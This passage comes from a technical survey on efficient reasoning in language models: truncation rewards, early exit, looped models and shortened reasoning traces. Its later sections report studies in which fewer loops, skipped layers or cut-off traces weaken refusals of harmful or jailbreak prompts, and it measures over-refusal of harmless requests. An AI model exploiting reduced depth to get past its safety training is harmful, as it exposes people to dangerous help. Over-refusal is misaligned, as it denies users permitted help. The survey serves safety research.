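- **Zero reward.** *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives 1 for a right answer within the limit and 0 for everything else.
- **A negative reward.** *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for an attempt that is too long.
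- **A graded penalty.** The penalty starts before the limit and grows as the attempt approaches it. If it runs from 6,000 to 8,000 tokens, an attempt of 7,000 loses half the full amount.
- **Exclusion.** The update ignores truncated attempts.

DAPO, a widely used training method from 2025, includes both the exclusion of truncated outputs from training and a graded penalty, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The argument for exclusion is that penalizing a truncated output also makes the model less likely to produce the correct reasoning that came before the cut.

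To see what each choice encourages, suppose a model is close to the limit on a hard question. If it guesses now, it is right 10% of the time. If it continues, it finishes in time with the right answer in 40% of attempts and hits the limit in the other 60%.

| Treatment of truncated attempts | Average reward for guessing | Average reward for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| −1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
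| Left out | 0.1 | 1.0 (finished attempts only) |

Giving truncated attempts a reward of zero favours continuing here, but it would favour guessing if the chance of finishing fell below 10%. A reward of −1 favours guessing much sooner, because a wrong answer then gets a higher reward than a late one. If the update leaves truncated attempts out, running over the limit carries no penalty, so training does little to encourage brevity. A graded penalty also lowers the reward for right answers that come close to the limit, which encourages the model to leave a margin.

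*DLER* (2025) samples 16 attempts for each question and gives zero reward to any that are too long. If all 16 are too long, they all score the same, and a training method that compares attempts learns nothing from the question. Questions on which all 16 attempts succeed are typically easy and need only short answers. When these questions dominate, the model learns to write too little and leaves much of its budget unused. *DLER* discards both kinds of question and draws new ones.

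Whether excluding truncated attempts works better than penalising them seems to depend on the token limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that DAPO's training was more stable and more successful with exclusion at a limit of 16,000 tokens, but that the penalty worked better in its own training at a limit of 32,000. The model trained with the penalty also wrote shorter outputs and still did better when the test allowed 64,000 tokens, especially on programming.

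*Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning, found a similar pattern. Excluding truncated attempts helped with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but tended to make responses longer with a limit of 20,000. At the higher limit, most truncated attempts were unproductive and contributed little to learning. A lower limit cuts off more reasoning that was going well, so penalizing truncated attempts is more likely to punish good reasoning when the limit is low.

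A cap on response length during training can make a model write less, even without an explicit length penalty. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses hit the cap at the start of training. A response cut off before its answer can't earn a positive reward, and the model produced fewer such responses over time. A cap during training can change how the model reasons from the first token, even when it is later allowed far more tokens, whereas a cap applied only when the model is in use leaves the text before the cut unchanged.

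## Stopping at an earlier layer or loop

A system can also save computation by running fewer layers for each token, which can change the words but doesn't cut the text short.

For one token, early exit works like this:

1. The model runs a layer.
2. The system converts the layer's output into probabilities for the next token, a step that normally comes only after the last layer.
3. It computes a confidence score.
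4. If the score reaches a threshold λ, the system takes the most probable token and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise, the next layer runs and the check repeats.

If no layer passes the check, the last layer decides as usual.

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) introduced a system called CALM and compared three confidence scores. The first is the gap between the two highest token probabilities, so probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 give a score of 0.5. The second measures how similar a layer's output is to the previous layer's, since a state that has stopped changing may already be final. The third comes from a small classifier that predicts whether the current top token matches the full model's choice.

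The probability gap let the model skip the most layers, but it requires computing probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every check. In one news summarization setting, CALM used 2.6 of the decoder's 8 layers per token and ran an estimated 2.6 times as fast, even though the decoder did about twice as many arithmetic operations. The speedup is possible because the next layer can start while the system computes the probabilities. CALM's threshold comes from the same kind of statistical test as certified stopping rules, applied to the whole text.

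Early exit would save little computation in some models. Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, read out the top token after each of the 32 layers of Llama 1 7B as it completed a short Python function. A token needed 23.45 layers on average, so even a perfect exit rule could have saved only about a quarter of the computation. For one token, the model predicted "range" as early as layer 7, switched to something else between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range". Exiting while the prediction had changed would have used more computation than exiting at layer 7 and given a worse result. Jazbec and colleagues saw the same problem, a lack of conditional monotonicity, in image classifiers.

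### Filling in for the skipped layers

Skipping layers for one token causes a problem for later tokens. Each layer has an attention step, which gathers information from earlier tokens. For each earlier token, the layer stores a key, which helps determine how much weight that token gets, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. If a token exits after layer 3, layer 6 has no key or value for it, so when a later token reaches layer 6, the attention step there can't gather information from the token that exited.

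CALM copies the token's last state up to the skipped layers, and each of those layers computes its own key and value from the copy. This takes much less computation than running the layers in full.

To measure the harm from copying alone, Schuster and colleagues used an exit rule that compared each layer's prediction with the full model's and stopped at the first match. The summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text, compared with 38.32 for the full model. The rule used an average of 1.53 of 8 layers, far fewer than in the Llama example, partly because they had trained every layer to predict the next token.

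Copying the finished keys and values instead of the state lowered the score to 23.02. Every layer computes keys and values with its own weights, so those from layer 3 don't fit layer 6. Leaving them out can be even worse. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) removed the keys and values of skipped layers from their 8-billion-parameter system, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 66.6% to 0.8%.

### How one changed token affects the rest

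The longer the text, the more likely it is to differ somewhere from the full model's output. If each token has an independent 1% chance of differing from the full model's choice, a text of 100 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one difference. Some differences don't matter, as in Schuster and colleagues' example of a concert described as "long and wonderful" instead of "wonderful and long". But a changed token can also alter the text after it.

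They tested this by changing one token at different positions and letting the full model write the rest. Earlier changes lowered the quality of the whole text more, because more tokens came after them. CALM can therefore use a threshold that starts high and falls:

λ(t) = 0.9λ + 0.1 · e^(−τt/N)

t is the position in the text, N is the maximum length, and τ sets how quickly the confidence threshold falls. With λ = 0.8, τ = 4 and N = 100, the threshold is 0.82 at the start, about 0.73 halfway through and 0.72 at the end.

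### Training a model for early exits

LayerSkip changes training so that early layers give better predictions. It skips layers at random, skipping later layers more often so that the model relies on them less. It also trains the final readout step to work on the output of earlier layers. The table shows accuracy for Llama 2 7B with and without this extra training.

| Test | Original, 32 layers | Original, 16 layers | LayerSkip, 32 layers | LayerSkip, 16 layers |
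|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 77.4% | 62.2% | 77.8% | 75.7% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 46.0% | 38.9% | 43.1% | 40.2% |
| TriviaQA (open questions) | 58.5% | 0.6% | 56.8% | 11.8% |
| NaturalQuestions (open questions) | 25.1% | 0.1% | 23.2% | 4.1% |

Multiple-choice scores fall much less at half depth than scores on open questions. A multiple-choice answer is one token from a short list, while an open answer needs several correct tokens in a row from the whole vocabulary. Part of the multiple-choice result may be misleading, though. Four original models all score 62.2% or 62.3% on BoolQ at half depth, which suggests that each gives the same answer to nearly every question.

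LayerSkip training can also make the failures harder to notice. When stopped at layer 20, the original Llama 2 7B answered a programming prompt by repeating the word "bridge". The version with LayerSkip training produced readable text about Egypt at the same layer, but the text included the false claim that only one of the three great pyramids at Giza had survived.

LayerSkip can also check the early predictions. Suppose the first layers draft six tokens, one at a time. The remaining layers then process all six together and produce the full model's choice at each position. If the first four match and the fifth doesn't, the system keeps the four, adds the full model's fifth token, and starts a new draft. With greedy decoding, the text should match what the full model would have written. Elhoushi and colleagues report speedups of 1.34 to 2.16 times. Every token in the final text still goes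 through all the layers, so the method saves time more than computation.

The training itself can reduce accuracy somewhat. Llama 3 8B scored 66.5% on MMLU before LayerSkip training and 60.5% after it, with all layers running in both cases.

### Loops and exit gates

Recurrent-depth models make it easier to change the depth, because each loop uses the same weights. Ouro runs its whole stack of layers up to four times. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduces it in sizes of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and reports results that match those of ordinary models with up to 12 billion. Huginn repeats only a middle block of layers and runs the layers before and after it once. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huginn's scores on reasoning tests improve with more loops, sometimes dramatically.

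Ouro's exit gate gives a probability λₜ of stopping after loop t, if the model hasn't stopped already. The overall chance of stopping at loop t is therefore

p(t) = λₜ · (1 − λ₁) · … · (1 − λₜ₋₁)

If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 after the first three loops, the model stops after loop 1 with probability 0.2, after loop 2 with 0.4, and after loop 3 with 0.2. The remaining 0.2 goes to loop 4.

According to *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026), Ouro's developers first trained the gate and the model together, with a penalty that kept the gate from favouring any depth too soon. They then froze the model and trained only the gate. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) explains that in this second stage the gate learns from how much one more loop improves next-token prediction. If a loop raises the probability of the right token from 0.50 to 0.80, the improvement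 is ln(0.80/0.50), or 0.47. A rise from 0.90 to 0.91 gives only 0.01, so the gate learns to stop.

*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that looped models typically perform best at one particular depth and get sharply worse with more loops. Loops also haven't replaced written reasoning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that Huginn scored significantly higher on GSM8K when it wrote out its steps than when it relied on its loops alone.

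### When stopping early gives a better answer

Later layers can make an answer worse if the prompt contains mistakes. Suppose a user gives a model five labelled film reviews as examples, but has swapped "positive" and "negative" in all of them. The model may label new reviews more accurately if it ignores the examples. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy with wrong examples often peaked at a middle layer and then fell. Exiting early on such prompts was more accurate than running every layer for most of the paper's datasets, over a broad range of thresholds.

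Their system exits when the most probable answer is probable enough. If no layer reaches the threshold, it discards the examples and answers from the question alone. To choose the threshold, they score each question by comparing the system's answer with the answer the model gives without any examples:

- 1 if the examples turned a right answer into a wrong one
- −1 if they turned a wrong answer into a right one
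- 0 if they made no difference

They then certify that the average stays below a limit. Improvements have negative scores, so if 10 answers in 100 get worse and 15 get better, the average is −0.05, which meets a limit of 0.05. Earlier methods counted improvements as zero, so the average would be 0.10 and the same threshold would fail. Counting improvements let the system run 53% fewer layers on average in the classification tasks. That figure compares two ways of setting the threshold, not the system with the full model. The rule also lets gains on some questions offset losses on others.

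In a test with passages instead of examples, the system discarded misleading passages 3.0% of the time and helpful ones 0.9% of the time. When it discarded a misleading passage, answering without it did better than exiting early on 71% of questions. But the system kept misleading passages 97% of the time, and any protection in those cases had to come from exiting early.

Wynn and colleagues didn't allow exits in the first half of the layers, where predictions were often confident but wrong. Their tests used short answers, and they warn that a threshold for single tokens may work less well on a long harmful response, where a model might be highly confident about only one or two tokens.

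### Fewer loops and harmful requests

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found in *Who's asking?* that a model's safeguards against harmful requests act mainly in its later layers, so a prediction from an earlier layer can differ from the safe final output. A system that exits early may therefore lose some of the benefit of the model's safety training.

*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) tested Huginn and four versions of Ouro on 260 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones from public safety tests, changing only the number of loops. A separate model judged whether each response was harmful and whether it refused the request.

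They report two main measures. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful prompts that get real help. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero.

Models often produce broken text when they run few loops, and the judge may count rambling on a harmful topic as help. The researchers therefore dropped any response in which more than 25% of the three-word sequences repeated earlier ones, or more than 2% of neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice. For example, the filter would drop "I can help you I can help you" because two of its six three-word sequences (33%) are repeats.

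| Model | Depth | Math accuracy (GSM8K) | Harmful compliance | Refusal gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 loops | 78.3% | 7.9% | 73.7 |
| | 2 loops | 70.0% | 23.6% | 56.5 |
| | 1 loop | 43.3% | 27.0% | 26.4 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 loops | 77.5% | 3.8% | 82.7 |
| | 3 loops | 79.2% | 5.4% | 78.5 |
| | 2 loops | 69.2% | 20.5% | 64.4 |
| | 1 loop | 30.8% | 62.2% | 13.3 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 loops | 80.0% | 3.5% | 83.4 |
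| | 2 loops | 78.3% | 5.4% | 80.1 |
| | 1 loop | 51.7% | 34.4% | 46.3 |

Ouro models labeled "Thinking" have extra training in reasoning. At half depth, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 89% of its math accuracy, but the number of harmful prompts it complied with rose more than fivefold, from about 10 to about 53. An operator who checked only the math score would see a modest loss and miss the rise in harmful compliance.

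Those two figures make the contrast look larger than it is, because the accuracy figure is the share retained, while the other is a multiple of a small starting rate. Measured the same way as accuracy, the refusal gap kept 78% of its full-depth value. The accuracy figure is also uncertain because it comes from 120 problems. Assuming the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a gain of about 3 points to a drop of 19.

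At half depth, harmful compliance in the larger model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, rose only from about 9 prompts to about 14, which could be chance. It rose clearly only at one loop, where the filter still kept 96% of the responses to harmful prompts.

### How solid the result is

The researchers repeated the measurement in four ways, because depth also changes the length and fluency of a response:

- **Plain generation.** The model writes up to a fixed token cap.
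- **Forced answers.** The system closes the reasoning trace at a limit, and only the answer counts.
- **Equal length.** For each prompt, they cut the responses at every depth to the length of the shortest.
- **No generation.** They compare the probability of a sentence that begins to comply with that of a refusal.

With two or more loops, the first three gave refusal gaps within 3.5 points of each other. With one loop, the gaps differed by up to 15.6 points, but all three fell sharply.

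The fourth method avoids problems with broken text. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave the complying sentence a higher probability on 40.5% of harmful prompts at full depth and 77.0% at one loop. On harmless prompts, the share rose only from 76.0% to 78.0%. Azizi and colleagues estimate that the increase was 30.3 points larger on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, with a 95% interval of 21.4 to 39.1. Calculating the difference from the four shares gives 34.5 points, which is also inside the interval. These shares aren't rates of harmful behaviour, since the model helped with only 3.8% of harmful prompts when it wrote its own response at full depth. The method found no effect on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking.

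The evidence that refusal fades faster than math ability is also mixed. At one loop, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 16.1% of its refusal gap and 39.8% of its math accuracy, a difference of 23.7 points (95% interval 4.6 to 43.0). The differences for Ouro-1.4B (19.4 points) and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking (9.0 points) were in the same direction, but both intervals include zero. The filter left only 98 harmful and 75 harmless prompts for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking at this depth, and these may not be typical of the full set. But the filter did not create the fall in the refusal gap between four loops and one, which was 69.4 points with the filter and would have been 86.3 without it.

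Long before the last loop, the models' internal states seem to reflect whether a request is harmful. Azizi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal state of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, it would score the harmful one higher 96.7% of the time after one loop and 98.6% after four. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, and the classifier may rely partly on differences in wording between the two sets of prompts. The researchers also found that the internal pattern associated with refusing was still forming after one loop. It was closest to its final form in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the model that lost the least.

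As a control, Azizi and colleagues removed layers from Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model of similar size. With three quarters of its layers, it solved just 1 of the 120 math problems, compared with 88 at full depth, so we can learn little from that test about a model that still works. With only 2 of its 28 layers removed, it kept 62.5% of its math accuracy and 89.4% of its refusal gap. They conclude that an ordinary model loses refusal last, while a looped one loses it first. But Qwen3-1.7B was never trained to work without those layers, while Ouro was trained to make predictions after every loop, so the contrast could come from that training as much as from the loops.

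### Can the gate or a router fix it?

Ouro's exit gate doesn't protect against the problem. In the setting that stopped earliest, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking ran an average of 2.44 loops for harmful prompts and 2.40 for harmless ones. One would expect this from a gate that learned only from next-token predictions, since a request can be easy to continue even when it should be refused.

The researchers also tested a router that used correct labels for harmful and harmless prompts and could give each group a different depth. Its refusal gap was close to the gap from giving every prompt the same depth, at the same average number of loops. For example, the gap calculated from Ouro-1.4B's rates is 73.6 points if harmful prompts get four loops and harmless ones get two. That averages about 3.1 loops on this set of prompts, and giving every prompt three loops produces a gap of 72.6 points.

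That comparison depends on the mix of prompts, and more than half of the test prompts were harmful. If only 1% of a service's requests were harmful, the same router would average 2.02 loops and still have a gap of 73.6 points, compared with 56.5 when using two loops for every request. The negative result therefore may not apply to ordinary traffic. But a real router would have to identify harmful requests by itself, and any it missed would get the weaker behaviour of the shallow setting.

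### Safety training at random depths

Standard safety training corrects only the output of the last loop. Azizi and colleagues tried choosing a loop at random for each training example, so that the model also learned to refuse when stopped at an earlier loop. The table compares the results for Ouro-1.4B.

| | Released model | Trained at the last loop | Trained at random loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, 1 loop | 27.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
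| Harmful compliance, 2 loops | 23.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Harmless prompts refused, 1 loop | 40.0% | 86.5% | 58.5% |
| Harmless prompts refused, 2 loops | 15.1% | 44.9% | 27.5% |
| Harmless prompts refused, 4 loops | 15.0% | 23.6% | 17.6% |
| Math accuracy, 1 loop | 43.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% |
| Math accuracy, 2 loops | 70.0% | 61.7% | 66.7% |
| Math accuracy, 4 loops | 78.3% | 80.0% | 78.3% |

Both kinds of training nearly eliminated harmful compliance, but at shallow depths, training only at the last loop did so largely by making the model refuse most requests. Training at random depths reduced this excessive refusal. At one loop, the refusal gap was larger with random depths (37.1 to 52.0 points) than with the last loop only (2.4 to 11.8 points) in all three repetitions with different random seeds.

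The paper describes the method as losing no accuracy at full depth. Accuracy there ranged from 73.3% to 78.3% across the three repetitions, and the table shows the run at the top of that range. The loss is larger at one loop, where the model refuses more than half of all harmless prompts and so isn't much use. Two loops look like a more realistic setting, though the model still refuses harmless prompts nearly twice as often as the released version.

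The method worked better on Huginn. The released model had little safety behaviour, so the researchers first gave it standard safety training. Harmful compliance was then 3.1% at 32 loops and 19.4% at four. With random depths, it stayed at or below 4.0% from 1 to 32 loops.

### Skipping layers in ordinary models

Some systems let a token skip individual layers and continue with later ones. Li and Harris tested two of them, FlexiDepth and DiffSkip, both built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. FlexiDepth can skip whole layers in the second half of the model, while DiffSkip skips only part of the work inside a layer. Li and Harris also built SafeDepth, a system that takes safety into account when learning which layers to skip.

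| | All layers | FlexiDepth | DiffSkip | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, WildJailbreak | 8.3% | 41.7% | 31.3% | 30.2% |
| Unsafe responses, HarmBench-HJ | 9.0% | 55.4% | 45.6% | 25.3% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 4.4% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| Math accuracy, GSM8K | 70.4% | 65.7% | 63.3% | 66.6% |
| General knowledge, MMLU | 67.0% | 65.5% | 63.4% | 58.8% |
| Trillions of operations per response, WildJailbreak | 3.97 | 7.07 | 14.05 | 5.34 |
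| Trillions of operations per response, GSM8K | 3.70 | 3.19 | 6.78 | 2.60 |

FlexiDepth kept 93% of the full model's math accuracy, but its rate of unsafe responses on WildJailbreak was five times as high. This pattern resembles Ouro's, although Llama has no loops. It suggests that looping isn't the cause, and that models can lose refusals early whenever training prepares them to do ordinary tasks with less computation. FlexiDepth also refused more harmless requests on XSTest, so it became worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

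Li and Harris then restored FlexiDepth's skipped layers in one phase at a time. Restoring them only while the model read the prompt cut unsafe responses on WildJailbreak from 41.7% to 9.6%, but raised refusals of harmless requests to 27.6%. Restoring them only while the model wrote its response lowered the unsafe rate to 36.4%. With all layers running in both phases, the unsafe rate was 7.6% and the model refused 7.2% of harmless requests.

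They conclude that more computation isn't always safer. In another test, they restored one layer at a time while the model read the prompt. Restoring either of two layers cut the unsafe rate from 50.0% to 21.9%, while restoring the last layer changed nothing. These percentages fit a sample of only 32 prompts, which would mean that unsafe responses fell from 16 to 7. This is fair evidence that some layers matter more than others, but the evidence that an extra layer can do harm is weaker. Restoring all layers while the model wrote its response raised the unsafe rate slightly on two tests, from 11.9% to 13.2% and from 1.6% to 2.2%. In all seven cases where a single layer reversed the outcome and two automatic judges agreed on it, the response was safe when the layer ran.

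SafeDepth's router decides for each token and layer whether to run the layer or replace it with a small substitute that needs less computation. In the first phase of training, the router learns to save computation while maintaining the quality of the text. In the second, for requests that got an unsafe response, the training procedure changes some of the router's decisions, generates the whole response again, and rewards the changes that made it safe. This search happens only during training, not when the model is in use.

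The router improved on FlexiDepth in most respects, but its unsafe rate on WildJailbreak was still 3.6 times that of the full model. The rates on this test are consistent with a sample of 96 requests; if so, SafeDepth and DiffSkip differed by only one response. SafeDepth's lead on HarmBench-HJ is much clearer. The 8-point drop on MMLU is also larger than the paper's description of "largely preserving task performance" suggests.

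Skipping layers doesn't always reduce total computation, since the responses can get longer. SafeDepth used 30% less computation than the full model on GSM8K, partly because its responses were 13% shorter. On WildJailbreak it used 35% more. Its responses there were about twice as long as the full model's, which were mostly short refusals. DiffSkip repeated itself in 92% of its WildJailbreak responses and nearly always reached the 1,024-token cap, so it used more than three times the computation of the model it was meant to speed up.

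## How shortening the reasoning affects refusals

Running fewer layers or loops can weaken a model's refusals. When the reasoning is shortened instead, every layer still runs for every token, but the model has less of its own text to draw on when it answers. This could make it more or less likely to help with a harmful request.

The effect of shortening the reasoning on refusals depends on the model. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) compared four open models at different reasoning lengths. With less reasoning, three tended to help with harmful requests less often, and the fourth more often. In each model, refusals of harmless requests tended to rise or fall along with refusals of harmful ones. If a model refuses 20 more of every 100 harmful requests and 20 more of every 100 harmless ones, the difference between its two refusal rates stays the same.

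There are three ways to shorten the reasoning, and results for one needn't hold for the others:

- The model doesn't reason at all. It answers in non-thinking mode or after an empty trace.
- The model starts to reason as usual, and the system closes the trace midway and forces an answer.
- Training teaches the model to write shorter traces, which it ends itself.

Cutting a reasoning trace midway may remove a safety check that the model would have written later, while a model trained to be brief could keep that check and drop something else. Researchers have directly tested the first two for safety, but there is less evidence on the third.

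### Why reasoning might protect

A model without a reasoning trace has to begin refusing or helping with its first words, whereas a model with one can first work out what the request is for and whether its rules allow it to help. Deliberative alignment, a training method used for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, relies on this reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes how the model first learns from examples to recall written safety rules and reason about them in its trace. Reinforcement learning then rewards it according to a judge model that takes safety into account. If such a model has to answer early, it may not have reached the relevant rule.

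The reasoning trace influences whether a model refuses. Yamaguchi and colleagues collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, four models wrote five traces and then five responses from each trace, and an automatic grader scored every response from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full help). Scores varied much less among responses from the same trace than among responses from different traces. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a trace was only 0.003. If the outcome were always settled before the reasoning began, fixing the trace would make little difference. These results show that different traces lead to different outcomes, but not that models refuse more reliably with a trace than without one.

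Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, argue that reasoning gives models a significant safety advantage. They tested 32 open models with adversarial prompts, which are written to get past a model's safeguards, and the three safest were all reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. These models ranked highest even though the scoring was stricter for them, since a response counted as safe only if both the reasoning trace and the answer were safe.

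However, the ranking compares models that differ in much more than reasoning. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 models also reason, yet they were among the most vulnerable. GPT-OSS-20B did well in both its fast and slow thinking modes, so its training may matter more than the length of its reasoning.

### Answering without reasoning

A better test compares the same model with and without thinking. Ri and colleagues did this with 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones, many of which look risky. For each prompt, they generated 32 responses with thinking and 32 without, and recorded whether most responses in each set were refusals.

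Turning thinking on left the majority outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set. When the outcome did change, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning mostly moved towards helping, while GPT-OSS-20B mostly moved towards refusing, for both harmful and harmless requests. GPT-OSS-20B's shift would be expected if deliberative alignment works through the reasoning trace, but one model is not enough evidence that this training is the reason.

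The table shows how the models did with their usual reasoning. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Helped with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests | Refusal gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | 7.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | 8.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | 14.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | 28.6 |

The gaps are small partly because the researchers chose difficult prompts, and all the harmful ones were adversarial. On AdvBench, a set of more direct harmful requests, Qwen3-8B helped with only 11.9%. Ri and colleagues left such tests out of the main comparison because the models did too well on them for differences to show. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how reasoning length affects responses to plainly worded harmful requests.

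Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, tested the DeepSeek-R1 models with an empty reasoning trace, with a short fixed thought, and with forced longer reasoning, in which they suppressed the closing marker up to ten times or until the trace reached 10,000 tokens. The models were safer in all three settings than by default, and safest with the empty trace. Since both shorter and longer reasoning helped, length alone can't explain the result. Ri and colleagues found that making their models reason past the natural end of the trace changed little.

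The advantage of an empty trace may also come partly from the scoring. The main measures in *SafeChain* cover both the trace and the answer. On one of its two test sets, 22.4% of responses had an unsafe trace but a safe answer. If the comparison of the three settings used the same scoring, removing the trace would make all of these responses count as safe, even if their answers stayed the same.

### When the model chooses whether to think

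Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples of reasoning about maths, code and other problems, none of which contained harmful content. They then gave each model 300 harmful prompts. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

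| Harmful responses | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training (no traces) | 30 of 300 (10.0%) | 40 of 300 (13.3%) |
| After, all responses | 61 of 300 (20.3%) | 76 of 300 (25.3%) |
| After, with thinking | 58 of 139 (41.7%) | 71 of 181 (39.2%) |
| After, without thinking | 3 of 161 (1.9%) | 5 of 119 (4.2%) |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the training made the models less safe mainly when they reason before responding. But the models could respond with or without reasoning, so the responses with reasoning and those without it answer different requests. A model can refuse an obviously harmful request in one sentence, without reasoning first. The requests it reasons about may be ones it was more likely to help with anyway.

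The 3B model's results before training suggest how much this could matter. It wrote no reasoning traces then, yet it gave harmful help on 30 prompts. If all 30 were among the 139 prompts it later reasoned about, 22% of that group would have ended in harmful help even if neither the training nor the reasoning had any effect.

The total rose from 30 to 61 on the same 300 prompts, so the training caused the rise, apart from any random variation, and selection can't explain it. The training both changed the model's weights and taught it to write traces, and either could be responsible.

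The 3B model can think without producing such a high rate of harmful responses. When Zhu and colleagues repeated its training with a penalty on changes to the internal pattern associated with refusing, the model thought in every response and only 10% were harmful, the same as before any reasoning training. With the penalty, the 7B model thought in only 18% of responses, but 42% of those were still harmful. These results don't isolate the effect of thinking either, since the penalty also changes the weights.

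Qwen2.5-14B didn't become less safe after the same kind of training, and it almost never wrote a reasoning trace. This would be expected if the reasoning causes the harm, but the larger model may also have been less affected by the training in other ways.

Running one of the trained models twice on the same 300 prompts, once with a reasoning trace and once with an empty one, could settle the question. Ri and colleagues made this kind of comparison with other models.

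In 67% of the harmful responses with thinking, the trace mentioned a safety or ethical concern, so a model can raise such a concern and still give harmful help.

### How early the outcome settles

Cutting a trace short would make little difference to refusals if its first few sentences settled whether the model refuses. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from the model's internal state at the first token of the trace. Given one request the model went on to refuse and one it helped with, the classifier identified the refused one 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. When it labeled requests one at a time, its accuracy on refused requests and its accuracy on the others averaged 76% to 88%. Guessing would give 50% on both measures.

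Some requests lead to a refusal whatever the reasoning trace contains. A classifier can predict refusals well by recognising those requests, even if the reasoning decides the outcome for the rest. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't show that every outcome is already settled.

Ri and colleagues also cut traces after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length and forced eight responses from each shortened trace. They scored disagreement among the eight as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that are refusals. The score is 0 if all eight agree, 0.44 if they split seven to one, and 1 if they split evenly. The average score was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut, and they conclude that later reasoning rarely changes the outcome.

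The score doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it compares the eight responses only with each other. If all eight helped after 20% of the trace and all eight refused after the full trace, the score would be 0 both times.

In another, more convincing test, they looked for places where a trace switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards help, and forced 100 responses before and after each switch. Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a switch, and 71% to 92% of the switches had no significant effect on the responses.

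Yamaguchi and colleagues found that whether a model will refuse or help is settled earlier in the reasoning for some models than for others. For each model, they selected 32 prompts for which this outcome depended strongly on the reasoning trace, then had the model rewrite the rest of the trace from successive points. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often settled the outcome. Of two opening sentences with almost the same meaning, one could lead to refusals in all 15 continuations and the other to help in nearly all of them. For GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually, so cutting the reasoning short is more likely to remove text that affects it.

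Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, made two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models begin their reasoning traces with a single safety-related word. The share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe response fell from 37.4% to 4.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7-billion-parameter one. In these models, the opening of the trace therefore affects the outcome as well as predicting it.

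### Cutting the trace and closing it

In the tests by Ri and colleagues, refusal rates also changed with where the reasoning was cut. As GPT-OSS-20B used more of its reasoning trace, it helped with fewer harmful requests but refused more harmless ones. The other three models mostly became more likely to help with both. Forcing an early answer therefore tends to make GPT-OSS-20B refuse less often and the others refuse more often.

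Closing the trace could also affect refusals. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to estimate from a model's internal state how likely the model was to refuse, and applied it to every token of the trace. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose during the reasoning and stayed high, then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that close the trace. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop, and in some the score rose.

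Forcing an answer also inserts closing tokens. Yin and colleagues tested whether this causes the same drop by cutting the reasoning short and inserting the closing token themselves. The drop was smaller than after full reasoning, and the models refused more often. The size of the drop therefore depends partly on how much reasoning comes before the closing token.

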